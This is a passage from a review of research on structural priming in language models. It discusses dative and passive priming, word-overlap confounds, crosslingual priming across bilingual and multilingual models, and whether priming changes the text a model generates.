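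which is 12% for $\rho=-0.72$ and 11% for $\rho=-0.77$. The observed share is therefore two to three times what chance would produce. This calculation, which Jumelet and colleagues do not make, is rough because real scores need not follow a bell curve. Still, it suggests that the models do have a genuine priming effect in the core set, with a large amount of item-by-item noise and a bias towards one structure on top of it.

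Part of that bias comes from the opening words that PO and DO targets share. When Jumelet and colleagues left those words out of the score, priming became more balanced.

### Which words of the target benefit

The token-level scores show where the remaining effect occurs. If a prime such as "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" made the model assign a higher probability to a thing before a person, the benefit should appear at the first noun after the verb, where the target mentions either "the ball" or "the boy". People already show priming at this noun, but in the core set the models did not show it consistently in both directions. Their priming was clearest at the next word, which is "to" in a PO target and "the" in a DO target.

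The priming appears where the two structures take different grammatical forms. A model that tracked only the order of things and people, without grammar, should instead show priming at the noun, so the result counts against one of the main alternatives to a grammatical explanation. It shows little more than sensitivity to word classes, however, because a model could produce it by treating "for" in the prime and "to" in the target as members of one class.

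Jumelet and colleagues then allowed prime and target to share words. Any kind of overlap made priming stronger and more balanced between PO and DO, but which target words became more probable depended on the kind of word shared. When nouns recurred, only those nouns became more probable, which looks like simple repetition.

Repeating the verb, by contrast, raised the probability of the verb and the preposition, as expected, but also of the two nouns after the verb, which the prime did not contain. After a DO prime with the same verb, the model gave a higher probability to nouns for people directly after the verb, while after a PO prime it favored nouns for things. Copying words cannot produce this effect, which resembles the lexical boost in people.

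Repeated articles and prepositions also boosted priming strongly. If a PO prime and a PO target both contain "to", simple copying is enough to explain the boost, as with "από" in Greek. Copying does not readily explain the effect of articles, because a PO prime and its DO counterpart contain the same ones. "The baker sent the lady the cake" and "The baker sent the cake to the lady" both have three instances of "the", so copying "the" should help a DO target equally after either prime. But in the DO sentence, "the" directly follows the noun "lady", while in the PO sentence "to" follows "cake". A model that carries over the pattern of a noun followed by "the" would gain from a repeated article only after the congruent prime.

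Such a pattern is partly structural and partly lexical. It resembles the frames with some words built in that Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg suggested people might store, so structure and repeated words are not always mutually exclusive explanations.

### What predicts the size of the effect

To compare these influences, Jumelet and colleagues fitted one regression for PO and one for DO on 30,000 items, half from the core set and half from the sets with similar or repeated words. The regressions predicted the priming effect measured from the point where the targets diverge. Shared verbs, prepositions and articles were among the strongest predictors. Similarity of meaning had a weaker effect, and the overall similarity of the two sentences had none.

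Language models differ most clearly from people in how strongly shared prepositions affect priming. Psychologists have found that structural priming in people does not depend on repeated function words, but Jumelet and colleagues conclude that priming in language models relies heavily on lexical cues, and that function words matter more than content words.

The 15,000 core items contain no repeated words, so word overlap cannot explain the priming they show or the variation among them. The regression shows what makes priming stronger when words do recur. All the predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the rest may be due to abstract structure, noise or unmeasured properties.

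Two other predictors are harder to reconcile with a simple copying mechanism. One is the surprisal of the prime. The more improbable the model found the prime, the more strongly it primed both PO and DO targets, which is the inverse frequency effect. The other is the verb's preference for one structure, which Jumelet and colleagues calculated as the average of

$$\log P(s^{PO})-\log P(s^{DO})$$

over the sentences $s$ with that verb. A positive value means that the model prefers the verb in a PO sentence. Verbs with a preference for PO produced stronger priming of DO, and vice versa, as they do in people.

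The verb preferences also help explain the bias towards DO. Most verbs in the corpus had a PO preference in the models, so most DO primes used a verb in its less expected structure and had a stronger effect. American English, however, appears to favour DO by about two to one. Jumelet and colleagues suspect that the models' preference partly reflects ordinary transitive verbs that precede a prepositional phrase. The ranking of verbs varied widely between models and had little relation to the ranking in human data.

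*Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) also found an inverse frequency effect in language models, which was stronger in larger models. Jumelet and colleagues argue that the effect shows priming in models is far more intricate than repetition. That seems fair for the core items, where there is nothing to repeat. It is less persuasive for items with shared words, because an unusual sentence could also strengthen the model's memory of its individual words. The effect also does not show that the model has learned from the prime in the way the learning account says people do, because human text already contains the pattern and a model could have picked it up in training.

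### People and models on the same sentences

These comparisons all set model results against human experiments that used different sentences. *Structural priming in humans and large language models* (Sinclair, Klimovich-Gray and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on the same material. According to Pucci and colleagues, the study found that language models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words, which may mean that repetition affects models more than it affects people. They also report that the study found that people and models can differ substantially in the direction of the effect on individual items, and that priming in models is reliably stronger for DO.

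An average can hide the disagreement on individual items. Two groups of scores can have the same positive mean even when the items that produce priming in one produce the reverse in the other. A match between the human and model averages is therefore weak evidence that the two have the same mechanism. The abstract of Sinclair's October 2024 talk, *Are Language Models good models of human linguistic behaviour?*, had already mentioned differences between the "macro" and "micro" levels when people and models respond to the same sentences.

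The models may still have an abstract representation. If priming depends on how surprising a verb is in a given structure, and the models' verb preferences differ from people's, then models and people could disagree on many items while sharing the same general mechanism. The weaker fit with shared function words is more informative because it points to a specific cause and agrees with the regressions of Jumelet and colleagues.

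Human priming also varies with the setting. In *Structural Priming in Narrative Contexts*, Guliaeva, Konopka and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 22 native English speakers as they read 80 seven-sentence stories, each with three dative primes and a dative target. In these preliminary data, brain responses showed priming only for PO targets, at the second noun phrase after the verb. The researchers found no significant effect when they looked only at the scalp regions taken from the 2026 comparison, which used isolated pairs of sentences. So a model that matches people on isolated pairs might not match them on connected text.

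### How much priming is left without shared words

The clearest evidence comes from the dative core set, where prime and target share no words. GPT-2 Large assigned the target a higher probability after the congruent prime in 65.4% of PO cases and 72.1% of DO cases, compared with about 50% for a model without priming. If the two percentages describe the same items, at least 37.5% of them must show priming in both directions, which is close to the top of the range that Jumelet and colleagues found. The effect is real but unreliable, since even in one of the best-performing models, a PO target is no more likely after a PO prime than after a DO prime in about a third of cases.

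This rules out the hypothesis that priming is *only* the repetition of words. A model that only copied words would not favour "to" after a prime with "for", or a noun referring to a person after a DO prime with the same verb. Premise 3 therefore holds in a modest form, in which some of the information that passes from prime to target concerns the form of the sentence rather than its particular words.

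The evidence does not support stronger versions of the claim. The effect depends on whether the prime makes sense, so the representation is not independent of meaning. Only one experiment suggests that it is hierarchical, and a partial sequence match could also explain the result. Repeated function words add so much to the effect that any single-language experiment that allows them will overstate how abstract the priming is, unless it includes a control such as a model that does not know the language.

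Even the modest claim is hard to test for passives in English, because the prime and target share the word "by". The core set also cannot rule out that "to" and "for" act as the same word in priming, since a model may represent them similarly. Removing these last shared words requires writing the prime in another language.

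## Whether one representation serves several languages

If a model reads "El camión es perseguido por el taxi" ("The truck is chased by the taxi") and then gives a higher probability to an English passive about something else, it cannot be repeating "by", because the Spanish sentence doesn't contain that word. Crosslingual priming therefore removes the word-repetition confound that weakens most single-language experiments. It is also relevant to premise 4 of the causal argument, that two languages that prime each other share a representation.

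The written overlap between languages is small but not always zero. Dutch and English share the words "is", "in" and "hand" and use the same punctuation. A model may also split words of related languages into some of the same pieces. Written Greek shares almost nothing with English because it has its own alphabet.

### Early evidence from recurrent networks

*Cross-language structural priming in recurrent neural network language models* (Frank, 2021) tested five LSTMs trained on 225 million words of web text, about half Dutch and half English, with sentences from the two languages mixed in random order. A bilingual version of the Chang network had already shown crosslingual priming, but it had learned only miniature languages that its designers wrote by hand.

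Frank used sentences such as "The wizard guards the king and the princess protects the prince with her life". A reader at first takes the wizard to be guarding both the king and the princess, and has to reinterpret the sentence at "protects". A comma after "king" prevents the mistake. Frank measured how much higher the network's surprisal at "protects" was without the comma. If priming occurs, a prime with a comma should widen that gap by making the version with a comma easier, and a prime without one should narrow it.

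The network learned from each prime by updating its weights, as in the Chang network, and its old weights were restored afterwards. The prime had the expected effect within and between languages. In the regression, the priming coefficient was 0.031, and the effect was only slightly weaker between languages (an interaction of −0.002).

The two kinds of prime differ only in the comma, which is the same in Dutch and English. The networks also had a single vocabulary entry for any word spelled alike in both languages. Some of the crosslingual effect could therefore come from what the networks learned about commas.

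### Seven multilingual models

Michaelov and colleagues ran what they believe was the first crosslingual priming experiment on transformers. They tested five sizes of XGLM, from 564 million to 7.5 billion parameters, and two of PolyLM, with 1.7 and 13 billion. Only XGLM 4.5B was deliberately trained on all seven languages in the study. The other XGLM models were not meant to cover Dutch or Polish, and the PolyLM models were not meant to cover Greek.

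The sentences came from eight published experiments with bilingual people. Some had collected spoken descriptions and had no written targets, so Michaelov and colleagues reconstructed the targets and had native speakers check them. They also swapped prime and target in four of the sets to test the opposite direction, for which no human results existed. The table shows how many of the seven models had a significant priming effect after correction for multiple tests.

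| Language paired with English | Alternation | Primes in the human experiment | Models with priming into English | Models with priming from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | Dative | 192 | 6 | 7 |
| Dutch | Genitive | 192 | 7 | 7 (swapped set) |
| Spanish | Active/passive | 128 | 4 | 5 (swapped set) |
| Greek | Active/passive | 48 | 5 | 2 (swapped set) |
| Polish | Active/passive | 64 | 4 | 1 (swapped set) |
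| German | Dative | 32 | 1 | 2 |

Most models showed priming on eight of the twelve sets. (For English to Spanish, the paper's text lists six models with priming, but the *p*-value for XGLM 564M is 0.51, so the table has five.) The Dutch results are by far the strongest. In XGLM 4.5B, for example, every Dutch effect had a *p*-value below 0.0001.

The weak German results are puzzling because German is about as close to English as Dutch is. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the human effect was small too, and that the original experimenters thought this might be because German uses its prepositional dative more restrictively than English does. The German test was also much less sensitive, with a sixth as many primes as the Dutch sets. From German to English, all seven models favoured the matching structure, although only XGLM 7.5B did so significantly. That looks more like a weak effect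 in a small sample than no effect. From English to German, the models disagreed on the direction of the effect.

The Greek set includes a negative control. All five XGLM models showed priming from Greek to English, and neither PolyLM model did. The test statistic *F*, which grows with the size and consistency of an effect, was between 5 and 12.3 for the XGLM models and 0.13 and 0.54 for the two PolyLM models. If the effect came from a superficial feature, such as passives being longer than actives in both languages, the PolyLM models could have shown it without knowing Greek. (They did show priming from Greek to Greek, but probably by repeating a preposition.) Priming from English to Greek can't serve as a control because three of the five XGLM models also did not show it.

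### Stray Dutch and Polish in the training data

Four of the XGLM models showed priming from English to Dutch, although their developers had not included Dutch in the training data and these models should have been a negative control. Three of the four also showed priming from Polish, another language that was not meant to be included. Word repetition cannot explain this, so Michaelov and colleagues searched the training data for text in languages that should not have been there.

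XGLM's training data is not public, so the researchers estimated how much of each language it contained from a similar public collection. They sampled about 100 million tokens in each of 16 languages, including German, Russian and English, and discarded paragraphs that did not match their language label. They then ran two language-identification programs on each remaining sentence and scaled the resulting proportions up to the 500 billion tokens in XGLM's training data.

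| Method | Estimated stray Dutch tokens | Estimated stray Polish tokens |
|---|---|---|
| cld3 program alone | 152.5 million | 33.4 million |
| fastText program alone | 10.6 million | 7.8 million |
| Both programs agree | 1.8 million | 1.5 million |

The estimates for Dutch differ by a factor of 86, so they show little more than that the training data contained some Dutch. They may also be too low, because they leave out 14 of XGLM's 30 languages. But even the lowest estimate may be enough Dutch to produce priming. Michaelov and colleagues cite an early version of the bilingual experiments by Arnett and colleagues, in which fewer than a million tokens of a second language produced it.

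A list of a model's intended languages therefore doesn't reliably show which languages were in its training data. The Greek control is probably safer than the Dutch one, since a program can recognise stray Greek by its alphabet, and the lack of any effect suggests that the PolyLM models were trained on very little of it.

### Sixteen models with a known history

Arnett and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by training their own models, 16 versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters each. Each model learned English and one other language, either Dutch, Spanish, Polish or Greek. For each language pair, half the models learned English first and half learned it second.

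All the models trained on only their first language for 64,000 steps. For the remaining 64,000, the "simultaneous" models trained on equal amounts of both languages and the "sequential" models on only the second. The experimenters sampled two billion training tokens per language. They also recombined the original Spanish, Polish and Greek sentences into more prime-target pairs, so that every set had 144. This makes the sets more comparable than those in the earlier study, though recombined pairs add less information than new sentences would.

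Crosslingual priming appeared only after training on the second language began. In the simultaneous model that learned English and then Dutch, the effect was stable after about 600 steps. Each step used 128 sequences of 128 tokens, half of them Dutch, so the model had trained on about 4.9 million Dutch tokens by then. That is more than the lowest estimate of stray Dutch in XGLM's training data and less than the other two estimates.

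This timing is a better control than the comparison between XGLM and PolyLM, which differ in many ways besides Greek. Here the same model is compared before and after exposure to Dutch, which is the main change. In the simultaneous models, priming also emerged at about the same time as accuracy jumped on BLiMP, the test of English grammar. Arnett and colleagues interpret this as a link between priming and knowledge of the second language.

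By the end of training, English targets were more probable after a matching prime in all the simultaneous models that had learned English second. Results were less consistent for the models that had learned English first. Priming from English was significant for Dutch datives and for Greek, but Dutch genitives and Spanish showed only a nonsignificant trend in the expected direction.

Arnett and colleagues conclude that priming is less robust for Polish and Greek than for Dutch and Spanish, and they attribute this to how similar the languages are to English. This holds overall, but the effect is significant from English to Greek and not from English to Spanish, which does not fit a simple ranking by similarity. With only four languages, all Indo-European, we cannot tell which property matters. Greek, for example, differs from English in its alphabet, its case endings, and its passive, which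 uses a single verb form where English uses "is" and a participle.

### When a model forgets its first language

The sequential models lost much of their first language, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Once training switched entirely to the second language, their surprisal on the first rose sharply and stayed high. In the models trained first on English, BLiMP accuracy fell quickly, levelled off around step 80,000, and was lower at the end of training than at step 10,000.

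All the sequential Dutch and Spanish models still showed priming at the end of training, as did the model that had learned English and then Polish, though the effects were smaller than in the simultaneous models. There was no lasting effect for Greek. The primes were in the first language and the targets in the second, so the models that showed priming were responding to the structure of sentences in a language they had largely stopped predicting well.

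### The advantage of English as the target

In both studies, priming into English was generally more reliable than priming out of it. Human experiments show a similar pattern, which psychologists usually explain by learning order, with people's first language priming their second more strongly than the reverse. But most bilinguals in these experiments learned English second, so the experiments can't separate the effect of learning order from the effect of English itself. Arnett and colleagues varied the order in which models learned the languages, and priming was stronger into English whether the model had learned it first or second. They suggest that the human pattern may also have more to do with English than with learning order.

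That is a reasonable hypothesis to test on people, but results from the models don't yet show that English itself is responsible, and at least four other things should be considered.

- **The amount of text.** Michaelov and colleagues suspected that XGLM had simply read too little Polish and Greek. Arnett and colleagues gave every language the same allowance and the asymmetry remained. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* also reports that the amount of training data had little effect on how much languages share.
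- **Word order.** English relies on word order to mark who did what, while Polish and Greek rely more on word endings and order their words more freely. A model may need a more explicit representation of order for English. Both studies favour some version of this explanation, and neither tests it directly.
- **Stray English.** In the model that learned Dutch first, surprisal on English fell quickly during the first half of training, when the model should have been reading only Dutch. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the Dutch data contained English, and they concede that extra English could strengthen priming into English.
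- **The scale.** Both studies use normalised probability, which hardly moves when a model already strongly prefers one structure. If a model considers passives with a named agent much less likely in Polish than in English, equally strong priming will look weaker in Polish.

The scale would be the easiest of these to check, since the log odds ratio can be computed from the same probabilities.

### Beyond European languages

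All the crosslingual sets in both studies pair English with another European language. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Bilingual Sentence Processing*, instead used Chinese and English to compare a transformer with a GRU, a recurrent network related to the LSTM. Both were translation models trained on 5.2 million Chinese-English sentence pairs.

The test set had 30 Chinese sentences for each of four structures (active, passive, PO and DO). ChatGPT wrote most of them from a few examples, and a bilingual annotator checked them. The models translated each sentence into English. The researchers then used BLEU, a score that counts matching word sequences, to compare each translation with two English references, one that kept the Chinese structure and one that did not. They report that the transformer was more accurate than the GRU by 25.84% for PO sentences and 33.33% for actives.

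These numbers are weak evidence of shared representations. The "prime" and "target" describe the same event because one is a translation of the other. Many sentence pairs in the training data probably also have matching structures, so the models may have learned to preserve structure directly from examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated content may have strengthened the effect, and they did not compare the models with people.

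In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) cover far more languages, training GPT-2 models each on English and one of 15 other languages. Eight of these are not Indo-European: Indonesian, Finnish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Thai, Korean, Turkish and Japanese. They introduced English either at the start of training or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of the 64,000 steps.

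For each BLiMP pair, the researchers translated the acceptable sentence into the model's other language and put the translation in front of the English pair. They then counted the pairs that the bilingual model got right and a model trained only on English got wrong, and the reverse. The translations changed the models' judgments in both directions. Japanese, Korean and Thai translations mostly interfered, while German, French and Spanish ones increasingly helped in the later layers of the network. A second translation program gave almost the same results, so errors by the first are unlikely to explain them.

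There is also an effect in languages from outside Europe, but it is a different one, because the test compares a translated prime with no prime rather than a congruent prime with an incongruent one. A translation of "The cats annoy Tim" shows that there are several cats, which could help the model choose between "annoy" and "annoys" even if no sentence structure carries over between languages. The interference from distant languages is also hard to interpret, because any unfamiliar text before an English sentence might disturb the model's predictions.

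Issam and colleagues also found weaker influence when the target was in the model's dominant language. This fits an explanation based on learning order better than one based on a special role for English, but their measure is too different to decide between the two.

In *Beetle*, Salhan, Arnett and colleagues (2026) trained and released 285 bilingual models with 125 million parameters each, covering 21 first languages, and tested them for crosslingual priming, among other things. Researchers can use the models to study the amount of training text (100 million to 24 billion tokens) separately from the schedule for introducing English (five options). English is always the second language, so researchers cannot use these models to separate the effect of learning order from the advantage of English as the target.

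None of these studies tested priming in a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Arnett and colleagues say that their small models may have lacked the capacity for pairs such as English and Greek, and that larger models might share more of their grammatical representations between languages.

### One structure or two linked structures

If a model shows reliable priming from Dutch to English with no repeated words, it may have one representation of the PO dative that serves both languages. It may instead have separate Dutch and English representations, linked so that activating one partly activates the other. Psychologists have debated the same two possibilities for bilingual people. In their 2018 review *Structural priming in bilinguals*, Van Gompel and Arai suggested that structures that are identical in two languages are shared, while similar ones may only be connected.

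The usual way to decide is to compare the strength of priming within and between languages. Let $x$ be 1 after a PO prime and −1 after a DO prime, and suppose that a model chooses between English targets according to

$$\log\frac{P(PO)}{P(DO)}=\begin{cases}0.5\,x & \text{after an English prime}\\ 0.5\,w\,x & \text{after a Dutch prime}\end{cases}$$

If a single representation serves both languages, $w$ should be 1. If each language has its own representation and the two are linked, $w$ is the strength of the link and will normally be lower. Suppose that changing an English prime from DO to PO multiplies the odds of a PO target in English by 2.7. If $w$ is 0.6, the same change in a Dutch prime multiplies those odds by 1.8.

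Neither outcome is conclusive. A very strong link would give a $w$ so close to 1 that no experiment could detect the difference. A single shared representation would give a $w$ of 0.6 if Dutch sentences activated it only 60% as strongly as English ones, perhaps because the model knows less Dutch.

Several experiments in people have found equal priming within and between languages, and others have found weaker priming between them. Ahn and Ferreira (2023), in *Shared vs separate structural representations*, suspected that the usual procedure hides a difference between the two. In that procedure, participants hear one language and answer in the other on every trial, which may keep both languages, and any links between them, unusually active. Ahn and Ferreira instead had Korean-English bilinguals complete 21 sentences with one structure in one language, and then describe pictures in separate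 blocks for each language.

English sentences primed English descriptions in both experiments. Korean sentences did not significantly prime descriptions in either language. Because the test did not detect priming even within Korean, the lack of priming from Korean to English is weak evidence for separate structures. When Ahn and Ferreira pooled the first halves of the two experiments, they found priming from English to Korean. They cautiously favour separate but connected structures, while describing their results as mixed.

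Repeated words also make it hard to compare priming within and between languages in language models. For Dutch dative targets in XGLM 4.5B, Michaelov and colleagues report an *F* of 386 after Dutch primes and 135 after English primes. Repetition could explain some of this gap, because a Dutch PO prime contains "aan" ("to"), which the Dutch target repeats. In PolyLM 1.7B, *F* is higher after English primes (141) than after Dutch ones (106). *F* is a crude measure of strength, but this result is hard to reconcile with a weak connection between the languages. A fair comparison would need Dutch primes that share no function words with their targets, as in the core set of Prime-LM.

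### Whether a model could learn the link from mixed text

Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could link sentences with the same structure without representing that structure as the same thing. Such sentences occur together more often than chance would predict, so a model could learn just that a PO sentence tends to follow another PO sentence. They consider this much more plausible within one language than between two, since a model would have to see the two languages side by side. But web text contains code-switching, in which a writer changes language partway through, and pages with a translation next to the original. Even a little of this could teach a model to associate a Dutch PO with an English one.

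The Greek control cannot distinguish a shared structure from a linked one. A model that was never trained on Greek can have neither, so both explanations predict no priming. The lack of priming before training on the second language begins cannot distinguish them either, for the same reason.

The period just after the second language is introduced is more informative. Arnett and colleagues trained on sequences that each contained a single language, so a model could see Dutch and English together only if some text was mislabelled or mixed. Their English-Dutch model had read about 38,000 short Dutch sequences by the time priming became stable. Few of these can have contained a useful pair of Dutch and English sentences, probably too few to teach the model an association for each structure. It seems more likely that the model had already learned from English to repeat a structure, and that Dutch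 sentences began to activate the same mechanism. If so, the two languages share at least one stage of processing.

Frank's networks support the same conclusion in a different way. Their training sentences came in random order, so the networks could not learn any regular relation between neighbouring sentences. A prime acted by changing the weights, so a Dutch prime could influence English only by changing weights that English also used. The shared comma is still a problem, since those weights may have been used more for punctuation than for clauses.

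Issam and colleagues tried to remove all mixed-language text by discarding sentences in which more than 5% of the words were in a second language. For Indonesian, they discarded about 48 million sentences. Their models still responded to the translated primes. This weakens the code-switching explanation, but only for their broader effect, and the researchers concede that language-identification programs make mistakes.

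The models that forgot their first language also provide some evidence for shared representations. Once a model is trained only on Dutch, nothing in its training would help preserve a separate English structure or a link to one. A shared structure would survive because Dutch sentences of that type would keep using it, and the model would lose only some of its ability to recognise the structure in English. This fits the weaker but persistent priming for Dutch and Spanish. The evidence isn't decisive, since a network can retain traces of something it no longer uses, and stray English in the Dutch data could have slowed the forgetting.

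These results make shared representations the better explanation for English and Dutch, and a plausible one for English and Spanish. The Polish and Greek results are harder to interpret. Priming for these languages is less reliable, and forgetting largely removes it, as one would expect if their structures were only loosely connected to the English ones. Van Gompel and Arai's suggestion would fit this pattern, because the Greek passive resembles the English one in function but not in form. But a small model that has not learned Greek well enough to recognise its passives consistently would produce the same results.

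## Whether priming changes the text a model writes

Most of the experiments so far scored sentences that the researchers had written. If priming affects a model's ordinary output, a prime should also change the sentences the model writes.

### From scored sentences to written ones

Suppose a model has to complete "The student sent the". It writes a PO sentence 2% of the time, a DO sentence 1% of the time, and something else, such as "The student sent the letter", the other 97%. If a PO prime raises the PO rate to 3% and leaves the DO rate unchanged, the PO share of the datives rises from 67% to 75%. That would look like a clear effect in a priming study, but a hundred completions would contain only about one more PO sentence.

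It also matters which sentences the researchers score. The probability that a model writes *some* PO sentence after a prime $P$ is a sum over all the PO sentences it could write:

$$P(\text{PO}\mid P)=\sum_{T\in \text{PO}}P(T\mid P)$$

A single target such as "The guest threw the pot to the lady" makes up a tiny part of that sum. A prime could raise the target's probability while lowering that of other PO sentences. Using many targets, as Prime-LM does, reduces this risk, but models rarely write such templated sentences unprompted.

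If a prime doubles a target sentence's probability, a model that samples from its unaltered probabilities will write that sentence twice as often in a long enough run. Sampling draws each token according to the same probabilities that researchers multiply together to score a sentence. However, many applications restrict the choice to the most likely tokens or always take the single most likely one. In the latter case, a prime that raises the probability of "to" from 0.30 to 0.45 does not change the model's choice if a full stop has a probability of 0.50 with or without the prime. To draw a conclusion about the structure as a whole, researchers also need targets that represent the sentences a model would write.

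Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Agree to Disagree?*, compared scoring with generation on a different topic, whether models refer to people with the wrong pronouns. They adapted three test sets to use both methods on the same items, and the methods disagreed on 20.2% of them. Some disagreement is unavoidable. If a model gives "she" 80% of the probability it assigns to pronouns, scoring will always select "she", while about one in five sampled completions will contain another pronoun. The score also depends on the words after the pronoun in the template, whereas a model generating text picks the pronoun before it writes what follows.

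The two methods disagreed more on some test sets than on others. On one set of ready-made templates, their agreement was close to chance (Cohen's kappa between −0.04 and 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On another set, whose templates came from the models' own completions, kappa was between 0.36 and 0.75. For priming, this suggests that fixed targets predict a model's text best when they resemble what the model writes anyway.

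Scoring given sentences is easier to defend than generation as a test of what a model knows. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical grounds for comparing the probabilities of paired sentences that differ minimally in meaning, and tests its predictions on 280,000 English and Chinese pairs. As predicted, probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not paired. This supports using matched targets to study what a model has learned about structure, which is separate from how often it will use that structure.

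An early experiment by Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), reported in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tested priming in text that models wrote. ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters, did the sentence-completion task that Pickering and Branigan had used with people, completing both the prime and the target. ChatGPT completed the target as a PO 71% of the time after a PO prime and 58% of the time after a DO prime. For Vicuna, the figures were 81% and 51%. Both models also showed the lexical boost.

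The test needs no access to probabilities, so it works with closed models. But Cai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both sentences were datives, discarding about a fifth of the data for each model. Their percentages are therefore shares among datives, like normalised probabilities, and do not show whether a prime changes how often a model writes a dative.

### Seven models complete a sentence

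Pucci and colleagues kept the completions that were not datives. They tested seven base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions, with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Each model completed stems such as "The student sent the" with nothing before them, after a sentence without a dative ("Roger is lucky."), or after a PO or DO prime that shared no words with the stem. The models could write up to 40 tokens and were not restricted to the most likely ones. A classifier labelled the first sentence of each completion as PO, DO or neither.

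Each cell gives the percentage of PO completions, then the percentage of DO completions. The last row is a simple average.

| Model | No prime | Non-dative prime | DO prime | PO prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 7.2 / 2.1 | 7.8 / 2.5 | 18.4 / 6.9 | 27.6 / 3.9 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 10.5 / 3.2 | 9.7 / 3.6 | 19.7 / 11.6 | 29.4 / 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6 / 1.7 | 7.5 / 2.2 | 20.3 / 7.5 | 24.2 / 4.0 |
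| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8 / 1.3 | 9.5 / 2.2 | 21.6 / 11.5 | 28.9 / 4.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 10.4 / 3.7 | 8.1 / 2.6 | 18.0 / 6.9 | 24.7 / 4.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 10.1 / 3.4 | 9.3 / 2.2 | 21.4 / 8.2 | 25.2 / 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 / 3.2 | 9.1 / 3.3 | 19.6 / 10.1 | 30.8 / 4.0 |
| Average | 9.1 / 2.6 | 8.7 / 2.6 | 19.9 / 9.0 | 27.3 / 4.3 |

On average, the models wrote a PO sentence 9.1% of the time without a prime and 27.3% of the time after a PO prime. A DO prime also raised the PO rate, to 19.9%, so much of the rise is not due to the PO structure. Both kinds of prime describe someone giving or sending something to someone else, or making something for them, and a model that has just read about one transfer is probably more likely to write about another. Comparing a PO or DO prime with no prime, or with the prime "Roger is lucky", therefore can't separate this tendency from structural priming.

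The decisive baseline is therefore a prime of the opposite dative structure, because it also describes a transfer. Compared with that baseline, a PO prime raised the PO rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and a DO prime raised the DO rate by an average of 4.7. Both increases were statistically significant in all seven models. Priming does change the text, but even after a PO prime, about two-thirds of the completions were neither PO nor DO.

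The rates can also be converted into the odds ratio that psychologists use, though Pucci and colleagues do not do this. The average rates give odds of 6.4 to 1 for a PO rather than a DO completion after a PO prime and 2.2 to 1 after a DO prime, so the ratio is 2.9. It ranges from 2.2 to 4.0 across individual models. In each family with two model sizes, the ratio is higher in the larger model, whereas Sinclair and colleagues found no such trend when they scored fixed targets. For people, the meta-analysis gave a ratio of 1.67 without the lexical boost, but the comparison is loose because the models could reuse words from the prime.

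### The absolute and the relative rise

Pucci and colleagues point out that a matching prime raised the DO rate more in relative terms, although the absolute rise was larger for PO. On average, a matching prime raised the PO rate by about 37% over the opposite-dative baseline and more than doubled the DO rate. They relate DO's larger relative rise to the inverse frequency effect, since DO is the rarer structure in the models' output.

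Most of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If the models wrote datives equally often after PO and DO primes, any increase in PO completions after PO primes would mean an equal decrease in DO completions, so the two absolute rises would be identical. They differ by 2.7 points only because the models wrote slightly more datives after PO primes (31.5%) than after DO primes (28.8%). The relative rise is larger for DO because DO starts from a much lower rate.

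A fairer test of the inverse frequency effect would measure how far each prime shifts the odds from their unprimed level. By that measure, the PO prime had the larger effect in four models and the DO prime in three, so these completions provide no clear evidence of an inverse frequency effect. The split may be mostly noise, because the unprimed DO rates are only 1.3% to 3.7%.

### Coherence and repeated words

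In another condition, the stem repeated the last person mentioned in the prime, as in "…gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". With this repetition, the PO rate after PO primes rose from 27.3% to 33.3% on average, and the DO rate after DO primes rose from 9.0% to 21.2%. The DO gain was significant in every model and the PO gain in all but Gemma 2 9B.

Pucci and colleagues call this a coherence effect but acknowledge that it is hard to separate from a lexical boost, since the stem repeats a noun. They compare the rates of matching completions with and without the repeated noun, but a coherent story about one person might contain more transfers of every kind. To tell whether coherence strengthens structural priming in particular, we would also need the rates of PO completions after coherent DO primes and DO completions after coherent PO primes.

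Completions that matched the prime's structure also reused more of its words. In Phi-2, for example, after unrelated primes, the average BLEU score against the prime was 6.7 for matching completions and 4.3 for the others. After coherent primes, the scores were 10.1 and 5.1. The pattern held in all seven models, and the gap was wider after coherent primes.

Pucci and colleagues describe the link between shared structure and repeated words as an association, not a causal one. They sorted the completions after the models had written them, and a PO completion will often share "to" with a PO prime because both are PO sentences. The link therefore does not show that structure makes a model repeat words, or that repeated words make it reuse the structure.

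### How far to trust the labels

All the rates in the table depend on the classifier, a version of BERT that the researchers trained on sentences built from templates. It labelled new template sentences perfectly. On hand-labelled completions, its overall accuracy was 0.90 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.89 for Phi-2 and 0.86 for EuroLLM 1.7B.

These figures make the classifier look better than it is, because most completions are not datives and are easy to label as such. The F1 score for PO, which combines the share of PO labels that are correct with the share of real PO sentences that the classifier finds, was only 0.72, 0.71 and 0.52 for the same three models. In EuroLLM 1.7B's completions, half the sentences the classifier labelled PO were something else, and it missed nearly half of the real PO sentences.

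If the classifier's errors were equally common after every prime, they would make a real difference look smaller but could not create one. With EuroLLM 1.7B, the difference would look about half its true size. But the errors may depend on the prime. A model that only repeated "to" after a PO prime might write more sentences like "The husband took the juice to the cinema", which is not a dative but could easily be mistaken for one. Word repetition would then look like structural priming.

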